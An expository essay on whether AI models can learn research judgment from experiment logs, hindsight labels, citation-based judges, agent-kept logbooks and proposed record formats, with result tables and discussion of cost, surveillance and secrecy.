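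The research evidence is thin and mixed. In Scientist World, offline reinforcement learning improved a small model's ideas. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* used a simpler method, which trained the proposing model to copy either all 300 recorded proposals or only those that had improved results. The table compares this with other uses of experimental records. Some tests were on ordinary language models, which write one word after another, and others were on diffusion models, which fill in a text gradually. The figures are average gains in real experiments, measured in different units for the two types of model.

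| How the model used the records | Ordinary models | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Copied all 300 proposals | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Copied only the successful proposals | −23.0 | −3.7 |
| Read all 300 records in its prompt | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Trained on predicted gains, with new experiments | 17.1 | 7.1 |

The records clearly contained useful information, because reading them turned an average loss into a gain. Copying the proposals didn't extract that information, even when limited to the successful ones. A few hundred examples may be too few, or the successful proposals may have suited the particular models they were tried on for reasons not stated in the proposals. These results come from filtered copying rather than full offline reinforcement learning, so they don't rule out better methods.

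### Grading old choices by later results

Many logs have no score for each decision. Hindsight labels supply one by using later events to grade earlier choices, as Anthropic's judge did when it read how a session had ended. The *Minecraft* project used hindsight more safely, to identify what a player had done rather than whether it was wise. In both cases, the model that makes the choice must not see the later information, because that information won't be available when the model works on a new problem.

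A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a risky choice was a good one. In the invented filtering project, the researchers gave the promising measure of difficulty a one-in-five chance of showing a real effect, and repeating the test required six runs. If a real effect would have been worth 60 runs, the repeat was a good bet, with an expected value of 12 runs (0.2 × 60). Judged only by its result, however, it would look like a mistake four times out of five. Averaging over a hundred similar bets would show that they were worthwhile, but few logs contain that many, and someone has to decide which bets are similar.

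Citations provide hindsight labels on a much larger scale. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period to tell from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. The best model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. On papers published in 2025, after the training data ended, it was right 83.1% of the time.

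The researchers then used a smaller version of this judge as the reward for training a model to propose follow-up ideas. A majority of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's in 81.5% of cases. The figure was 73.0% when an ordinary language model provided the reward, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

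Citations accumulate slowly and measure attention. A sound experiment that rules out a popular idea may get few of them, while a flawed method can get hundreds because later papers compare against it. Citations also reflect the average judgement of a whole field. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) reports that one researcher's taste can differ substantially from the general judgement, and a laboratory may be paying a researcher for that difference.

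### Do logs avoid the reward problem?

The strongest version of the claim is that a model trained on enough research logs doesn't need a good reward signal. This is easier to test if we split the problem into finding any success, paying for trials, and measuring the right thing.

| | Starting point for reinforcement learning | Outcome predictor | Offline learning and hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|---|
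| Finding any success | Helps most, if people in the log took the necessary steps | Helps pick good ideas, but something else has to propose them | Helps only if the log contains successes |
| Cost of trials | Fewer trials, each at full price | Replaces most trials, but needs new ones as the model changes | No new trials for training, but some to check the result |
| Faulty measure of value | Remains | Remains, and the predictor adds its own errors | Remains, and training can amplify it |

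The first row matters less for small problems than the *Minecraft* example suggests. Before any training, about 30% of the Qwen model's proposals for ordinary language models improved on the reference, so success wasn't rare. Current language models start with much of the knowledge that OpenAI had to extract from videos. A head start should help most in long projects, where success depends on several uncommon decisions, but these projects have the fewest complete logs.

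Logs help most clearly by reducing the number of experiments needed. Using 200 experiments where ordinary reinforcement learning would need more than 20,000 makes some otherwise impractical research feasible. But if gains on small models don't carry over to large ones, a reward based on small experiments is equally misleading whether there are 200 of them or 20,000.

For the same reason, progress on tests with reliable scores is weak evidence of progress on research without them. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of experimental taste, Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. They point out that they designed the tasks to be easy to check and to give quick feedback. A model may have learned to choose experiments well when it has a reliable score, and still be unable to tell when a score is wrong.

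Logs might help with faulty measures indirectly, because they sometimes record people discovering the fault, as when the researchers in the filtering project traced their first gain to a bug. A predictor trained on many such corrections could learn to flag early gains from new data-handling code, and a developer could lower the reward for those gains until somebody had checked them. This would work only if people had noticed the errors and the logs kept both the first result and the correction.

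## How could more of the research process be recorded?

Recording work as it happens is the surest way to keep both a mistake and its correction. In the invented filtering project, that would have meant writing "sorting wins by a clear margin" in month one, while both researchers still believed it. People who write up a project afterwards tend to leave such claims out.

Reconstruction can also make a record sound too certain. For example, a summary might turn the notebook entry "maybe try a lower learning rate" into a rule. *Notes2Skills* (2026) converts laboratory notebooks into instructions for AI agents and labels how sure the notebook's author was. In a test on 48 data files, simpler methods sometimes treated uncertain notes as too firm or missed firm instructions. Results got much worse when a model had to find the relevant statements itself.

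Recording work as it happens avoids most hindsight bias, but it captures only what passes through the recorder, so typed work is overrepresented and conversation is missing. It also preserves people's misunderstandings, which is helpful only if later entries correct them. In *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, an agent logs its hypotheses, observations and decisions as it works. To correct an entry, it adds a new one and leaves the old one visible but struck through. Because an agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, the software separately logs what the agent did.

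### A logbook kept by an agent

Hugging Face gave an agent running on Opus 5 a budget of 11,000 GPU-hours to find a better mixture of training data for a small model that answers questions about images. Each training run took about 38 hours, so the agent shut down while it waited, and a new session started when a job finished. The new session had no memory of earlier ones, so it began by reading a file with the scores of every completed run and a logbook of earlier sessions' findings and plans.

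Agents need such files to do their work. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using agents in mathematics and machine learning, tells agents to record every experiment, including failures, because clearing an agent's working memory erases any result it hasn't written down.

The Hugging Face agent trained 19 models, and its best mixture raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. It hardly used one of its options, which was to have another model write new questions and answers about images. The logbook explains why, and the explanation fits most of the fields of a decision record:

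| Field | The agent's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Eight GPUs can process about 57,000 images a day, and a training mixture has 9.65 million rows |
| Options | Use a computing slot to generate data, or to train on a new mixture of existing data |
| Expected result | A gain of about 0.002, a quarter of the noise level, even if the new data were perfect |
| Choice and reason | Stop working on generated data, because a day's output is only 0.59% of a mixture |
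| What would change the decision | Generating data a hundred times faster, or a different goal |
| Outcome | None, because the agent never ran a large job |

Few human records include a numerical forecast like this. But Hugging Face thinks the reasoning was a bit short-sighted, because several large jobs producing around two million examples might have helped, though nobody knows who was right.

The logbook also records a mistake and its correction. For three days, the scores on a set of science questions contradicted the agent's theory that the model knew the answers but lost points by explaining them. The agent tried two changes to the training data before it read the grading code. The grader accepted "B" with an explanation on the same line, but rejected it if a blank line came between them. One of the new models scored 64.6% with the original grader, below the baseline's 69.2%. With a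 corrected grader, it scored 77.6%, slightly above the baseline's 76.0%. A model trained on many such episodes might learn to check the grader sooner.

Hugging Face released the project's code, but the logbook isn't on its list of released components.

### Agent-Native Research Artifacts

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a standard format for research records, the Agent-Native Research Artifact, which would replace the paper as the main product of a project. It is a folder with four parts:

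- **Logic:** the problem, the claims, what would disprove each claim, and the experiments that test it.
- **Code:** the programs, with the reason for each setting and the range of values searched.
- **Exploration graph:** the questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction, linked to show which led to which.
- **Evidence:** the raw results and logs.

Failed branches stay in the exploration graph, each with a hypothesis, an explanation of how it failed, and a lesson. For the filtering project, the hypothesis would be that sorted documents speed up learning, the failure would be that the gain disappeared once the missing files were restored, and the lesson would be to check that both models read the same text. A decision entry lists the choice, the alternatives and the evidence, but not how confident the researcher was.

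At the end of each working session, a coding agent would fill in the folder for the researcher. It would pick out the decisions and results from their conversation and label whether each came from the person or the agent. An agent's suggestion would stay marked as a suggestion until the researcher confirmed it. This is close to live recording, although the agent writes each entry knowing how the session ended. For older projects, a separate tool builds the folder from papers, code and any surviving logs, but it can't restore what they omit.

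Liu and colleagues compared agents that read these folders with agents that read a paper and its code. For tasks without a published paper, a language model wrote one.

| Test | With the folder | With paper and code |
|---|---|---|
| Answering 450 questions about the research | 93.7% | 72.4% |
| The 35 of those questions that concern failed attempts | 81.4% | 15.7% |
| Reproducing results from 15 papers | 64.4% | 57.4% |
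| Improving a working solution, five tasks | Better final score on three | Better final score on two |

The large gap on failed attempts mainly shows that an agent can't answer questions about failures it was never told about. Some of the seven-point advantage in reproduction may come from knowing the grading criteria. Liu and colleagues built the folders partly from experts' checklists of what a reproduction needs, then graded the agents against requirements from those checklists. The agents with only the paper and code never saw the checklists.

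The last test is the most relevant to research judgment. Agents had eight hours and $50 to improve a solution to a machine learning problem, and the folders included unsuccessful attempts by earlier agents. The agent with the folder made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one, it started on a good idea after nine minutes, while the other agent noticed the same idea after six and a half hours. On another, the agent without the folder tried an approach, gave it up, and tried it again more than five hours later.

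On two tasks, however, the agent without the folder did better. On one, it thought of compressing the input, an idea that does not appear in the earlier agents' records, while the agent with the folder kept to an approach recommended in the records. With an older, weaker Claude model, the folder helped on both tasks. The comparisons appear to rest on one run per agent, so chance may explain some of the differences. But it is plausible that records of weaker agents' work help a weak agent and hold back a strong one.

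In all three tests, the agents read the records but did not train on them. The folders also came from existing material, so the tests don't show how well the live version works.

### Why failed runs took 90% of the cost

Liu and colleagues also tried to estimate the cost of discarding failures. They analysed 24,008 attempts by 21 models at 228 tasks, using logs from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Failed attempts accounted for 90.2% of the $63,483 total cost. An attempt counted as failed if it didn't reach the task's reference score, even if it made progress.

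The 31.6% of attempts that failed cost about $7.50 each on average, compared with about 38 cents for those that succeeded. The most likely reason is that agents usually fail the hard tasks, which are longer than the easy ones they pass. If METR had included more easy tasks, the failure rate would have been lower without any change in how agents work.

Liu and colleagues argue in an appendix that this 90% of the money was not necessarily wasted, because failed attempts rule out alternatives and become wasteful only if later agents repeat them. They estimate that 14.4% of the tokens went on rediscovering solutions other agents had found. A shared record could save some of those tokens, and some of the 44.8% spent on attempts that led to no improvement. The total saving is unknown, because nobody has measured how many of those attempts repeated approaches already known to fail.

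The figure is also a poor measure of the cost of failure in machine learning research. The paper's introduction attributes all the attempts to RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, but the appendix shows that most of the 228 tasks came from elsewhere, including some that agents almost never fail.

### What laboratory science can offer

Two proposals for recording more of science are mainly for laboratories. In *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* (2025), an essay for the American think tank the Institute for Progress, Ben Reinhardt proposes that the US government fund laboratories that record everything their scientists do, including body camera video, keystrokes and every instruction sent to a machine. The same organisations would do ambitious research and train models on the recordings, because he thinks nobody can know in advance which data will be useful.

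The programme would cost $2 billion over eight years. Twenty organisations would get $10 million each for a two-year pilot, and five would continue for another six years. The pilot would have to show, among other things, that scientists can still be productive under such heavy monitoring.

Body cameras would add little in machine learning, where most of the work happens on computers. But Reinhardt's point about recording people doing serious research still applies, since researchers solving practice problems for a camera don't have to decide whether to abandon six months of work. His proposal would also capture conversations, which agent logs miss. A Cambridge biology group led by Alasdair Russell already records some of its discussions, according to Air Street Press. Ideas become points on a graph, which branch when a meeting produces two plausible experiments and go dark when someone quietly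 stops pursuing them.

In *Experimental Attempts in Electronic Lab Notebooks* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Magas proposes a smaller project, a public dataset with one record for each experimental attempt. Each record would include the goal, the observations, any deviation from the plan and the researcher's response. It would also point to the text that supports any inferred label.

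This format would suit machine learning with few changes. In month two of the filtering project, the deviation was a script dropping several thousand files, and the response was restoring them and repeating six runs. An experiment tracker could store both next to the scores.

### Time, surveillance and secrecy

Keeping good records takes researchers' time, while most of the benefit goes to others. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) suggests that this is the main obstacle, but presents it as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Recording needn't take long. If each decision took ten minutes to record, the median project in ResearchTrails, with 15 decisions, would need two and a half hours. An agent could write the entries instead, and software could require an entry before each step, but somebody would still have to check them.

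Recording everything a researcher types or says is also surveillance, and promises about who will see the recordings may not be kept. Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* reports that Meta said even managers would have no access to its recordings of computer use. The recordings later turned out to be open to people across the company. Letting people opt out is fairer but makes the data less complete. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reports that Meta's staff could pause the recording or ask for an exemption. Researchers might well pause it when they are confused or arguing, which would remove some of the moments that papers already leave out.

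Companies have the most detailed logs and the strongest reasons to keep them secret. Reinhardt expects the profit motive to prevent companies from sharing, which is one reason he wants public funding. He would still let industry partners pay part of the cost in return for preferential access to the data. Companies could release old logs after a delay, but by then some of the research judgment they record would be out of date.

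Licensing is also difficult, because one project's log may contain a colleague's messages, another group's code and text written by an AI agent. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use a model's output to train competing models. Permissions would be easiest to agree on before a project starts. Researchers might also want to share some branches and withhold others, but the software from Liu and colleagues doesn't yet allow this.

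Records may also become less honest once somebody scores them. Air Street Press warns that people will start writing for the record after the fact, as scientists already do when they tidy their electronic notebooks. A laboratory that rewards accurate forecasts will probably get safe ones, such as "no effect", which is often right. Timestamps prevent some of this. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a research agent has to save its plans before running the experiments that use them, and can't delete earlier records. But a timestamp doesn't show whether someone believed their forecast. Laboratories would probably get more honest records if they didn't use them to evaluate staff.

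### Running the second choice

Better records wouldn't contain the results of options that nobody tried. An essay from Air Street Press suggests that funders set aside a small part of a grant to run the second choice when both options are plausible and the stakes justify the cost. The essay cites no trial of this, and there seems to be little scholarly work on the practice in research. But the statistics of offline reinforcement learning support the principle, since a fixed log can't be used to evaluate a choice that nobody made.

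Suppose a laboratory makes 200 decisions in a year, picks 20 of them at random, and runs both its first and second choices for each. If the first choice does better in 14 cases, the laboratory's judgment was right 70% of the time, with a margin of error of about 20 points, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 50%, no better than a coin toss, to about 90%. Halving the margin would take about 80 decisions tested this way. If every experiment costs the same, 20 extra experiments add 10% to the year's costs and 80 add 40%.

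The random selection matters because a laboratory that runs its second choice only when two options seem close, as Air Street Press suggests, will learn about its judgment in close cases but not about good ideas that it dismisses immediately. To include those ideas in the selection, it has to write them down. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which is about automated laboratories, recommends recording all the candidates behind each claim. This record also helps readers tell whether a result survived a fresh test or was only the best of many candidates.

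Some second choices would take too much compute to test. In the Hugging Face project, generating two million examples would have taken about 6,700 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 5,800 used for all 19 completed training runs. Even when there is enough compute, a single experiment doesn't show where the second choice would have led after several more steps. Agents can explore further on small problems, as they do in *Scientist World*.

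### Papers alone or papers plus histories?

Air Street Press also proposes a test of whether models can learn judgment from research histories that works outside the laboratory that recorded them. One model would learn from papers alone and another from papers plus decision histories. Both would then rank possible next experiments in unfamiliar projects before anyone knew the results. The models would be scored on how much their chosen experiments revealed relative to their cost, how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and how quickly they abandoned weak ideas. Histories that helped only in the laboratory that produced them would still be a useful record of its experience, but the model wouldn't have learned general research judgment from them.

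Two published experiments each cover part of this. Gong and colleagues compared papers with histories on unfamiliar projects, but measured only resemblance to the researchers' decisions. Liu and colleagues measured real improvements in performance, but on a task for which the agent was given records of earlier attempts.

The full comparison would need to give both models the same amount of training text, since otherwise the one with histories could do better just because it trained on more text. If each decision has two options and the models agree on four out of five decisions, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points in accuracy would take roughly 600 decisions, with results for both options in each. At three training runs per option, that is 3,600 runs, so the first tests will probably have to use small models and experiments that need little compute.
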